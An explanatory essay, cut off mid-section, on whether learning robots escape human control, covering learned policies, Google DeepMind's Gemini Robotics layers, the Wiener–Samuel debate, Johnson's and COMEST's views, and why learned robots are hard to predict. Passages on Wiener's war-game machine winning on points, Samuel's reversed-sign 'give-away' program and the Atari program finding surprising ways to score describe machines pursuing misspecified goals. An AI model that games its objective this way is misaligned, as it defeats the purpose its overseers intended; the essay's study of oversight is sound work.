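# Do robots that learn escape human control? Predictability, oversight and the limits their makers set

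## What is a learning robot, and who controls it?

A robot is a machine that detects its surroundings with sensors and acts on them with motors, wheels or grippers. This includes driverless cars and drones as well as machines with arms and legs. A learning robot gets at least part of its behaviour from data. Engineers collect examples of a task or let the robot practise it. A computer then fits a mathematical function that turns sensor readings into movements, so nobody has to program each movement individually. Most robots still follow fixed programs, but several companies now develop learning robots, and a few of these already work on production lines.

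People disagree about whether they still control such machines. One side argues that a robot that acts on learned behaviour and probability estimates is harder to predict, and to that extent independent of the people who build and run it. The other side replies that people still choose the task, the training data, the limits and when to use the robot, and so set the conditions under which it acts. The two sides often mean different things by "control" and "autonomy", and sometimes have different kinds of machine in mind.

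### From a script to a learned policy

The older kind of machine is the industrial arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the typical arm follows a completely defined script with minimal sensing and no learning, and factories were installing around 500,000 new ones a year by a 2019 count. A script for packing biscuits lists the positions and timings for closing the gripper, lifting, turning and letting go. If a box arrives ten centimetres out of place, the arm still releases the biscuits where the box should have been. But anyone who has the script can tell where the arm will be at any second of the shift.

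A learned policy takes the place of the script. In the usual notation it is a function

π_θ(a | o, ℓ)

which gives the probability of an action *a*, given an observation *o* and an instruction *ℓ*. The letter θ stands for the parameters, the very many numbers that training adjusts. The model card for one current policy, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists the same ingredients: text, camera images and the robot's readings of its own body go in, and actions come out as numbers. The output is a distribution because several movements will usually do. A hand can take a mug by the handle, the rim or the body, and the policy might give these grips probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent. Software then draws one action from the distribution, or simply takes the likeliest, and the next camera image starts the next round.

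Robots also use probability in perception. A camera image can't show for certain whether the shape behind a pillar is a person, so software estimates the probability that it is, and the robot acts on that estimate. Engineers call this probabilistic reasoning. The learned part of the system produces the estimate, but in many designs an engineer sets the probability at which the wheels must stop, such as 1 percent or 20 percent.

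Training takes two main forms. In imitation, human teachers perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the computer records the observation, the instruction and the teacher's action at each moment. Training then adjusts θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, in practice by maximising the sum of log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) over all recorded moments. In trial and error, or reinforcement learning, people write a reward, a score for good results, and training adjusts θ to raise the expected total score of an attempt. The engineers define success but not how the robot should achieve it, so the method that scores best may be one none of them had thought of.

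Imitation can also produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated on the robot performing it. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained one model on thousands of tasks from three different robots, along with text, images and video from the internet. A two-armed robot called ALOHA could then carry out tasks for which the team had collected data only on another robot, the Franka, and the Franka could carry out tasks recorded only on ALOHA.

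If the developer leaves θ alone after training, the policy is frozen, and the robot uses the same function throughout its working life. Its behaviour still varies because the light, objects and people around it vary. If the policy keeps learning at work, θ changes with what the robot encounters, so the function in use drifts away from the one the developer tested.

A middle course is to adapt a policy and then freeze it again. Google DeepMind reports that its on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. As engineers supplied more hours of data per task, success rose from 24.4 to 75.6 percent on one such robot, the Dexmate, and from 6.7 to 53.3 percent on another, the SO101, which still failed nearly half the time. With this approach, people choose when learning begins and ends, and they can test the result before the robot goes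 to work.

### The layers of a present robot

An imaginary two-armed robot on wheels clears tables in a staff canteen. Its policy is frozen, and the catering firm that runs the canteen has told it in plain words never to put anything on the stove. The parts such a robot needs exist, and Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026, shows how they fit together.

The top level is an embodied reasoning model, a language-and-vision model that plans. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how this planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes the user's instruction, observes the room, works out the steps, passes them down and tracks progress until the task is done. It takes in text, images, video and sound, but it outputs only text, so it cannot move any part of the robot by itself.

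The second layer is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a learned policy that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Below it, ordinary control software drives the motors. Google DeepMind recommends pairing its on-device VLA with low-level controllers that handle balance, force and collision-free motion, and with safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the report on the previous generation, shows how the two learned layers break down one instruction. A user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, and one of the steps it produces is to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks that step into actions lasting a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe, and can break these down again into motions such as closing the gripper. In the canteen, "clear table four"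 would become "put the blue cup in the rack", then a reach and a grasp, then currents in the motors of one arm.

The planner can be separated from the software that moves the robot. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that outside developers declare a VLA or navigation software as a "tool", which the planner can then call. Google DeepMind tested the planner with a real VLA, a simulated one, and a person who steered the robot remotely on the planner's instructions. In the last arrangement, the person supplies the dexterity to carry out the machine's plan, which reverses the usual roles.

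The planner also has to judge when a step is finished, and it is often wrong. ER 2 correctly sorted video frames into five levels of progress 57.4 percent of the time, while random guessing would score 20 percent if the levels were equally common. It scored 91.3 percent at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A planner that misjudges progress may start the next step too early, for example while the gripper is still holding the cup.

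Google DeepMind announced a newer version, with the same division of labour, on 10 November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes humanoid robots in two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, that pick loose parts out of bins and lay them in trays in the order each car needs. A reasoning model follows the workflow, and an action model moves the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time.

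The catering firm gave the rule about the stove in words, which go to the planner. The motor controllers work with angles, forces and speeds, none of which correspond to "stove". The rule is therefore an instructed limit, which the learned part has to interpret correctly and follow. The firm could add an enforced limit, such as software that blocks any arm movement into the space above the hob, whatever the planner or the VLA outputs.

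### Who decides what

Four parties have some say over the canteen robot. The developer builds and trains it, choosing the data, the network design, any reward, and the tests. More than 90 percent of the test runs during the development of Gemini Robotics 1.5 took place in simulation, with real robots as the final check, so a developer learns much of what it knows about a policy from simulation. The developer also sets terms of use. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) bars safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transport, and requires users to exercise discretion before using the model in commercial or public settings. The developer is often more than one firm. In the Mercedes-Benz plants, Google DeepMind supplied the models and the American robot maker Apptronik supplied the bodies.

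The deployer, here the catering firm, decides whether to use a robot at all, in which rooms and at what hours it works, which tools the planner may call, and whether to fence off the stove. Much of the responsibility for safety falls on the deployer. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* tells would-be testers that the company has not tried its models on every make of robot and that safe use is the testers' responsibility.

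The operator is the canteen supervisor, who tells the robot what to do and watches it. She can press the stop button or redirect the robot in everyday language, a feature that Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises. She cannot change θ and has probably never seen the data it was learned from.

Finally, a bystander eating lunch decides little beyond where to sit, but their presence can still change what the robot does. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear, though Google DeepMind described the same function in the previous generation as research and did not guarantee it as a safety system.

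This divided control is older than machine learning. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a poor interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any one person. The Therac-25 involved no learning. Control over a learned policy is divided in the same way, and the policy also produces behaviour that none of the people involved specified.

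### Autonomous, determined, predictable

When engineers call a robot autonomous, they mean that it can do complex work for long stretches without step-by-step human direction. Moral philosophers use the word for self-government, meaning that a person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own and can control her behaviour. The encyclopedia's entry on computing distinguishes these two senses, and a lot of loose argument comes from confusing them. The canteen robot is autonomous in the engineer's sense when it clears a table on its own, but that does not mean that it has motives or that anyone could fairly blame it.

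Some philosophers see autonomy as a matter of degree. In *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (2018) treated it as self-control that comes in many forms, and held that bacteria, oak trees and ants have the simplest ones without anything like consciousness. A robot that steers round a chair might rank low on this scale, as ants do, and people don't hold ants accountable for their actions.

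A second confusion is between "determined" and "predictable". An event is determined if what came before it fixes what happens, and predictable to a person if that person can say beforehand what will happen. A frozen policy whose software always takes the most likely action is, for practical purposes, fully determined, because the same image and instruction yield the same movement. The supervisor still cannot work out that movement in her head, and the canteen will never present exactly the same image twice. Totals can also be predictable when single outcomes are not. A casino cannot predict where the ball will land on the next spin, but it can forecast the month's takings closely. The 96 percent figure from the Mercedes-Benz plants supports the same kind of forecast. If the rate holds, a manager can plan a week around it without knowing which tray will go wrong.

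It may be true that a robot "only does what its program makes it do", but that doesn't show that anyone foresaw or controlled the act. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, insists that causation and control are different, and contrasts ballistic flight with remote control. A gunner causes the path of a shell and may predict it to within a few metres, but she can't change it once the shell has left the barrel. The pilot of a remote-controlled plane can change its course at any time.

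### What it takes to control something

Under Dennett's 1984 definition, A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a discussion card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, splits this into an intention about what the thing should do and the ability to bring that about. Following the ethicist Deane Baker, the card adds knowledge as a third requirement. Someone who does not know that an unlabelled device has an off switch does not control it, even if a colleague who knows about the switch does. Control need not be absolute, but it can be too limited to matter, as when an unmarked dial lets a user steer left or right but not choose how far.

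On this definition, control depends on which person and which states of the robot we mean. The programmer of the biscuit-packing arm can put it into any position it can reach. The canteen supervisor can stop her robot almost whenever she likes, provided the button works and she is near it. She can usually get it to clear table four, but she can hardly get it to take every mug by the handle. The developer can retrain the robot's grip over some weeks but can't stop it at a given moment during lunch.

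Engineers and lawyers use three terms for a person's role while a machine runs. With a human *in* the loop, the robot proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. With the human *out* of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene in time. More than one of these terms can apply to a layered robot at once. The supervisor might approve each line of the planner's list, which puts her in the loop for the plan, while the reaches and grasps happen too fast for anyone to approve. The 1.5-generation VLA can write out its next steps in words before it moves, and its developers say this lets them predict what it will do. That helps a supervisor on the loop if the movements match the words and she has time to read them.

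Suppose that one lunchtime the canteen robot sets a stack of plastic trays on the stove. According to the encyclopedia's entry on computing, most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal link between a person and the outcome, knowledge of what might follow, and the freedom to act otherwise. We can ask three similar questions about this or any other act of the robot. Did people set the conditions of the act, through the data, the task, the rule and the decision to run the robot near a stove? Could any of them have foreseen it, either as this act on this day or as the kind of thing that happens once in so many lunches? Could anyone have stopped it once the arm had begun to move?

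## If people build, train and start the robot, is everything it does their decision?

The first question about the trays on the stove is the easiest. People did set the conditions: the developer trained the policy, the catering firm put the robot to work near a stove, and the supervisor told it to clear the table. That doesn't necessarily mean they decided to put the trays on the stove. People were debating this kind of inference long before such robots existed.

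In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform". The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* uses her phrase as a heading for the argument that a computer can't think and is valuable for that reason. The British mathematician Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950 that people can give a machine orders without knowing everything it will do as a result. Machines often took him by surprise, he wrote, and he blamed the belief that they can't on a common fallacy, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees at once everything that follows from it. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what went on inside it.

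### Wiener: control that comes too late

Ten years later, people in this dispute could refer to a working machine. Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected both parts of what he took to be the ordinary person's view: that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in, and that people can therefore step in and change its course whenever they like.

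Wiener's main evidence was the game of checkers, or draughts. A simple program scores each possible move by a fixed formula, and an opponent soon learns how it plays. A learning program also reviews past games and calculates which version of the formula would have best fitted the wins, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reported that such programs became clearly better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and concluded that they escape the "completely effective control" of the person who made them.

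Wiener did not claim that programmers lose all control. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only after it had finished the job, when criticism no longer helps. Similarly, a driver can see a wall and understand what is about to happen, but too late to avoid hitting it.

He added that a working off switch is not enough, since somebody also has to know when to use it. He compared this with ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient can't stand up because he can no longer sense the position of his body. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The process is slow enough that the owner could have stopped it at any time, but he lacked the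 information he needed to see that he should.

Wiener's last point is that people may give a machine the wrong goal. Engineers could not train a machine for nuclear war on real wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that if people can't interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

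### What the checkers program learned

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who became Wiener's chief opponent, wrote the best-known learning program for checkers. Both men drew on this kind of program in their arguments, and it is simple enough to examine part by part.

The program looked several moves ahead and gave each resulting board position *s* a score:

V(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

Each *f* measures one feature of the position, such as how many more pieces the program has than its opponent. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much that feature counts, and whether it counts for or against the program. The program then worked backwards from the scored positions, assuming it would always pick the highest-scoring branch and its opponent the lowest. This gave it the best next move, usually in about 30 seconds.

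Samuel (1959), in *Some studies in machine learning using the game of checkers*, let the program find the weights by playing, partly against itself. One version adjusted its weights after every move, while the other kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If the adjusting version won, the other copied its weights. If it failed, the program made an arbitrary change to the weights and tried again.

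The weights a program learns can change which move it makes. Suppose a game-playing program scores positions on only two features, mobility and control of the centre, and must choose between two moves. The first gives mobility +2 and centre −1, and the second gives mobility −1 and centre +1. With weights of 1 for mobility and 3 for the centre, the moves score −1 and +2, so the program makes the second. With weights of 3 and 1, they score +5 and −2, so it makes the first. A person chose the features and the rule for adding them up, but the program learned the weights through hours of play.

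Samuel's checkers program learned through play, but he made some of the choices himself. He supplied a list of candidate features, which he called redundant and incomplete, and the program could select from it. He was tempted to teach it standard openings but didn't. He did fix one rule by hand, that having more pieces than the opponent is good. Samuel noted that if someone reversed this rule, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at that.

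Samuel's checkers program could beat him after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. That was a modest standard, and good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable". Years later, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still could not outplay the masters.

### Samuel's argument

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central sentences of his reply.

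Samuel held to this for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. In comments on an earlier essay of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) accused those who shared Wiener's later fears of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also pointed out that Wiener had been calmer in 1952, when he wrote that the dangers of machines were those of our own stupidities in material form, not those of an independent will. Samuel thought that this was still true.

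We can set out the reasoning of 1960 as follows:

1. A machine has no will. Unless it malfunctions, its program and its inputs fix everything it does.
2. People wrote the program, including any rules by which the program changes itself.
3. Whatever a machine does by following people's rules carries out their intentions, either those they specified or others derived from them.
4. So everything that a working machine does carries out people's intentions.

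However, Wiener had said that the checkers program's maker no longer controlled it completely, not that the program had a will. To answer him, Samuel also needs to show that a machine that "carries out our intentions" "is under our control".

The argument is right about causes, and Wiener could agree with that part. Every weight in Samuel's program results from features he listed, an update rule he wrote and games he started. A robot's learned policy, and therefore its actions, likewise depends on the training data and reward that people gave it.

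The problem is the word "derived". Samuel intended the program to use whatever weights won games, but it does not follow that he intended any particular weight. Similarly, a lottery organiser intends someone to win without intending any particular person to win. He is responsible for holding the lottery and for its rules, but he does not choose the winner.

Samuel also claimed that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are mere machines. Wiener's argument requires neither belief, because it rests on time and information. Parents and teachers shape a child a great deal, yet we still say that she makes her own decisions as an adult. Samuel could say this of people because he assumed they have a will that no mechanism explains. Philosophers still disagree about that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its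 entry on computing.

### Did he foresee it, and could he have stopped it?

Samuel's own program is the best evidence against his view on foresight. He started it without knowing the right weights, or even their signs, and later lost to it. If he could have predicted its move in every position, he could have played just as well by making those moves himself.

Samuel could have worked out any single move on paper, given enough time. The IBM 704 he used could do up to 12,000 additions a second, or 360,000 in a 30-second move. At one addition every five seconds, a person would need 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks, to do the same work. This illustrates Wiener's "sooner or later", since the person could work out the move, but only long after the game was over.

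Still, Samuel could foresee a good deal. Although he couldn't predict the program's particular moves, he knew that they would be legal and that it would try to keep its pieces and play to win, because he had fixed those things himself. This also weakens Wiener's warning that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. Wiener compares intelligent machines with clever Greek slaves who ended up directing their Roman masters, but slaves have aims of their own, and the checkers program grew stronger without acquiring any new aim.

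The give-away game, however, supports Wiener's fear that a machine could be given the wrong purpose. With one sign reversed, the program would get better at pursuing the wrong goal, and no amount of learning would correct the mistake. Samuel could fairly blame the programmer rather than the computer, but that wouldn't help anyone notice the mistake in time.

Samuel's checkers program is poor evidence about whether programmers can intervene. It printed each move and waited for its opponent to reply, and anyone who switched it off lost only a game. Samuel could stop it because checkers is slow and harmless, not because he had written the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story from a paper by Friedman about a programmer who was experimenting with a computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself. He released it on the internet, where it copied itself much faster than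 he had expected, and he lost control of it. This happened even though all of Samuel's premises hold, since the worm had learned nothing and the programmer had devised and started it himself. Friedman asks whether he was even negligent, given how little anyone then knew about worms.

### Nobody chooses the situation

Samuel mentions inputs only in passing in his premises, but they are a good part of the problem. The checkers program's moves depend on its weights and on the position in front of it, which the opponent has helped to create. In the notation for a learned policy, π_θ(a | o, ℓ), the developer sets θ, the operator gives the instruction ℓ, and the observation *o* comes from the canteen.

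By fixing θ, the developer settles how likely the robot is to make each movement in every situation that could arise. In that sense, all of its behaviour is already decided. Suppose the rack is full, the robot is holding a stack of wet trays, and the nearest clear surface is the hob. Perhaps nobody at the developer or the catering firm thought of that combination. In that case, fixing θ determined how likely the robot is to put the trays on the hob, though nobody chose that probability.

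Samuel explained in 1959 that he chose checkers partly because a game removes many of the complications of real life. Its rules are definite and known, which he did not think was true of many economic problems. In 1981 he wrote that most people in the early 1950s had failed to appreciate how hard it would be to connect a computer to the real world, and he pointed to the part vision plays in even the most menial factory tasks. A robot needs that connection, so checkers is a poor guide to how much of a robot's behaviour its makers have thought about.

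Ordinary software can also fail in situations that nobody chose. The encyclopedia describes an X-ray device that moved up and down a pole. A programmer wrote software that successfully moved it to whatever height the technician set. A technician then set it to the height of the table without realising that a patient was still lying there, and the device crushed the patient. The programmer had not considered that a patient might be in the way. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn argues that he had a moral duty to consider it, and this seems right. People may be to blame for an accident that they could and should have foreseen, but that doesn't mean they decided it would happen.

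Defenders of Samuel have a good answer to part of this, which is that people choose the range of situations a robot meets, even though nobody chooses each one. The catering firm has real control through its say over rooms, hours and fences, although it controls kinds of events and not single acts. This control also depends on someone having a rough idea of which situations are dangerous. The firm will fence off the stove only if someone has thought of the possibility that a robot might put things there.

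### Johnson: the makers' intentions travel with the machine

The American philosopher Deborah Johnson gives the most careful modern version of Samuel's position. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) argues that computers are part of morality without being moral agents. She starts from a standard account of action, which requires an agent whose mental states include an intention to act. Those states must cause an outward event, and the event must affect someone it can help or harm. A computer can meet all of these conditions except the first. Its inner states cause outward events that can hurt people, but it has no intention to act that arises from its own freedom.

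Johnson holds that a designed thing, such as a computer, has what she calls intentionality, meaning that its designers have set it up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. She does not conclude that computers are neutral objects like stones. Whenever a designed thing operates, she holds, the designer, the user and the thing itself are at work together.

Her first example is a landmine that soldiers buried during a war and that kills a child many years later, when nobody is operating it. The soldiers and designers never intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. In her second example, which involves learning, someone launches a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and gradually learns the most efficient way to break into each kind. After a while neither its designer nor its user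 knows exactly how it works. Johnson argues that this "makes no difference", since the program still "learns as it was programmed to learn". In her view, their ignorance means only that they are taking a risk and should be careful about what they release.

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had already taken the opposite side. According to the encyclopedia, they argued in 2004 that it had become too hard to trace the behaviour of some software to a responsible human being. They proposed to treat a program as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without direct control and adapts. Such an agent would be accountable but not morally responsible, like a search-and-rescue dog, which we recognise as the source of what it does and can correct. People could modify or delete a program that behaves badly without first finding out who was to blame. Johnson and Miller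 (2008) responded in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, arguing that computer systems should not be treated as separate from their designers. Johnson fears that once people regard a machine as an independent agent, they will stop examining those who built it and come to believe that nobody can control technology.

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek takes a position between the two. He agrees that a device is not a moral agent by itself, but holds that its contribution to an action can't be reduced to those of its designers and users, because it often shapes behaviour in ways its designers did not anticipate.

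Johnson has the stronger argument about who acts. Deleting a program may stop the harm, but it leaves open who should compensate the victim and who allowed the program to run. Her claim that ignorance makes no difference is harder to accept when the question is about control. A landmine's designers know both of its possible responses, which are to do nothing below a certain pressure and to explode above it. The designer of the learning program can't list all of its possible responses. Johnson accepts this when she writes that designers and users may set off consequences that they cannot foresee. She establishes that they decided to run a risk, but not that we may fairly blame them for every harm that results. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that with learning machines such blame is sometimes unfair.

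### People decide how much autonomy to allow

In the later paper *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, Merel Noorman and Johnson (2014) criticize debates about military robots for treating autonomy as a black box. People hear the word, which is a metaphor when applied to a machine, and assume that control has passed to the robot. Noorman and Johnson instead examine how designers and developers understand and build autonomy, and find that this considerably changes the questions about responsibility.

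Official definitions give them some support. In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board described autonomy as a capability that allows a particular action to be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. People have to set those boundaries. In the canteen, the engineer sets the threshold for stopping the wheels, and the catering firm decides whether the robot may carry knives and how many broken plates a month are acceptable. None of these people chooses a particular movement, but together they choose the robot's tasks and how much error to accept.

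Noorman argues in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) that whether people count as responsible for a robot's behaviour depends on continuing negotiations among them about what the technology should do and what responsibility should mean. Johnson is fairly optimistic about how such negotiations will turn out. According to Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check*, she thinks liability, insurance and public criticism will make sure that people take responsibility for the robots they create.

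There are two reasons for doubt. The first is that the people who negotiate responsibility can assign it to the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, has found that after an accident the media and the public tend to blame the nearest human operator, such as a pilot, who may have had very little control over the system. In the canteen, the supervisor would be an obvious person to blame, and the bystander eating lunch has no part in the negotiation.

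The second doubt is whether the negotiators know what they are agreeing to. The firm can agree to tolerate ten broken plates a month if tests have shown roughly how many the robot breaks, but it can't sensibly agree to a kind of failure that has never turned up in a test. The claim that people design a robot's autonomy is therefore strongest where they have measured the robot's behaviour in conditions like those it will meet, and weaker where they have only set limits and hoped that whatever it does within them will be acceptable.

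### A line between deterministic and cognitive robots

The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a UNESCO body that formulates ethical principles for decision-makers, adopted a report on the ethics of robotics in September 2017. In it, the commission tried to identify the point at which the old view of control no longer holds.

In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Tasioulas explains that report's central distinction between two kinds of robot. A deterministic robot follows a program that people fixed in advance, and its behaviour is highly predictable. The other kind learns from experience and revises its own algorithm. Tasioulas gives the example of a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Atari games such as Breakout and found ways of scoring that surprised its programmers, much as Samuel's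 program had surprised him. He calls such machines autonomous in two senses: they can act without a human decision, and people can't readily predict what they will do. Gènéthique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics* reports that COMEST called these machines "cognitive" and considered them unpredictable.

Wiener would have recognised this distinction, and it is a useful first sorting, but it fits present robots badly. The canteen robot learned its behaviour, but its frozen policy does not change at work. Its behaviour can be fully determined and still very hard to predict. Once Samuel stopped the learning, his program would also have made the same move every time in the same position, and it would still have beaten him. The worm and the X-ray device ran ordinary programs, and they surprised their makers. How well people can predict a machine depends partly on whether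 it learns, but also on how many different situations it meets and how many of those its makers have tested.

COMEST treated people as having a say over robots even when the robots' behavior is unpredictable. Its framework consists of rules for human beings, ranging from codes of conduct for engineers to international conventions. British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics* records that the commission recommended a complete ban on developing and using autonomous weapons. A government can follow that recommendation without predicting what any particular weapon would do, because people decide whether to build or use a weapon before it acts.

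## Why is a learned robot hard to predict?

Calling a robot unpredictable, as COMEST did, does not specify who fails to predict it or what they fail to predict. A sudden stop may surprise the canteen supervisor even though the developer expected several such stops a day. Other behaviour surprises the developer too, and some of it changes how often the robot fails, so even a forecast of its failures over the whole month turns out wrong.

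### Acting on an estimate

Suppose a person is in the canteen robot's way in 1 percent of its camera frames. The robot's detector raises an alarm in 99 percent of the frames that contain a person and in 2 percent of the frames that don't. Out of 10,000 frames, 100 contain a person, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 198 false alarms in the other 9,900. Since 99 of the 297 alarms are real, the probability *p* that someone is there after an alarm is one in three. Without an alarm, *p* is about one in 10,000.

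Whether the robot should stop also depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let C_stop be the cost of stopping for nobody, and C_hit the cost of driving on into a person. Stopping is a mistake only if nobody is there, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_stop. The expected cost of driving on is p × C_hit. Stopping is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_stop is less than p × C_hit, which rearranges to

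p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_hit)

If an engineer counts a collision as 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot stops whenever *p* is above 1 percent. If she counts it as only four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent. With either threshold, this robot stops at every alarm, and two times out of three no one is there.

People choose the costs, but *p* depends on the scene. Late in the evening, a person might be in the way in only 0.1 percent of frames. An alarm from the same detector is then correct less than 5 percent of the time. If its software takes the emptier room into account, a robot with the 20 percent threshold will drive on through an alarm that would have stopped it at lunch. The engineer never decided that the robot should ignore alarms in the evening, but this follows from the costs she chose.

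The supervisor and the people eating lunch can't tell which alarms are false, so individual stops surprise them. The developer can't tell either, but can forecast the number of needless stops quite well if the robot's probabilities are right. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the usual standard for a robot's confidence that it will finish a task: of the attempts with a reported confidence of 80 percent, 80 percent should succeed. We can hold a person detector to the same standard. If the detector doesn't meet it, the engineer's 1 percent threshold corresponds to some other actual probability, and the developer's forecast is wrong too.

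### Random draws

Some policies also use randomness by design. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways for a VLA to produce a movement. It can pick coded actions from a fixed list, much as a language model picks words, or it can calculate the movement directly. It can also start from random numbers and transform them step by step into a movement, a method called flow matching. With flow matching, fresh random numbers usually give a different movement for the same image and instruction.

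In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a policy repeatedly in the same scene, changing only the random numbers. Some runs succeeded and others failed. The movements may differ only slightly at first, but each one changes the next camera image, so the differences grow.

A learned robot's success can depend heavily on the random numbers it draws. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm that picked up a block 80 percent of the time when it drew new random numbers for every action. They then gave the same policy a fixed set of random numbers to use each time. With one set, the arm succeeded in 98 percent of 50 runs, and with another it succeeded only twice in 50.

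Developers can therefore remove this randomness without necessarily losing performance. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026), a policy without random noise succeeded in 81 percent of attempts at a tool-hanging task. Adding strong noise to its movements lowered success to 67 or 55 percent, depending on the kind of noise. Randomness can also be useful, though. A flow-matching policy succeeded in only 76 percent of single attempts at this task, but when it made eight attempts from each of 100 starting positions, at least one attempt from each position succeeded. A robot without randomness that fails from a given position would, at least in simulation, fail in exactly the same way every time.

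Random draws can even change the order in which a robot does things. In *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026), a policy tried to pack a lunch 32 times from the same start. Only three attempts succeeded, and these moved the objects in two different orders. Such differences may be unusual. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues report that diffusion policies, which also start from random noise, rarely show clearly different strategies in practice. An operator will more often see small variations in a reach or a grasp and can't know which will end with a dropped cup, though a developer who has run the policy hundreds of times knows roughly how often that happens.

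### Small errors that add up

A developer who trains a policy by imitation can check how often the policy's actions differ from the human teacher's in the recorded demonstrations. Suppose they differ once in 1,000 steps and a task takes 100 steps. We might then expect one mistake in ten runs.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why the real number can be much higher. The demonstrations contain only the situations that a competent teacher gets into. Once the robot makes a mistake, it may be in a situation that no teacher demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, everything after the first mistake goes wrong. If T is the number of steps and ε the error rate on the teacher's situations, each of the T steps has a chance ε of starting a failure that can spoil up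 to T steps. This gives the bound

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the robot's policy, π* is the teacher's, and J is the expected total cost of a run, with a cost of at most 1 per step. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the extra cost can be as high as 10, 100 times the simple estimate. Doubling the task's length quadruples the bound. Most tasks needn't be this bad, but growth with the square of the length does occur. In one known example, a program predicts a sequence from its own earlier predictions, and the formula Ross and colleagues quote gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

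Their remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learner act and have the teacher say what it should have done in the situations it actually reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy, and repeats the process. If ε now measures the error rate in the policy's own situations, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

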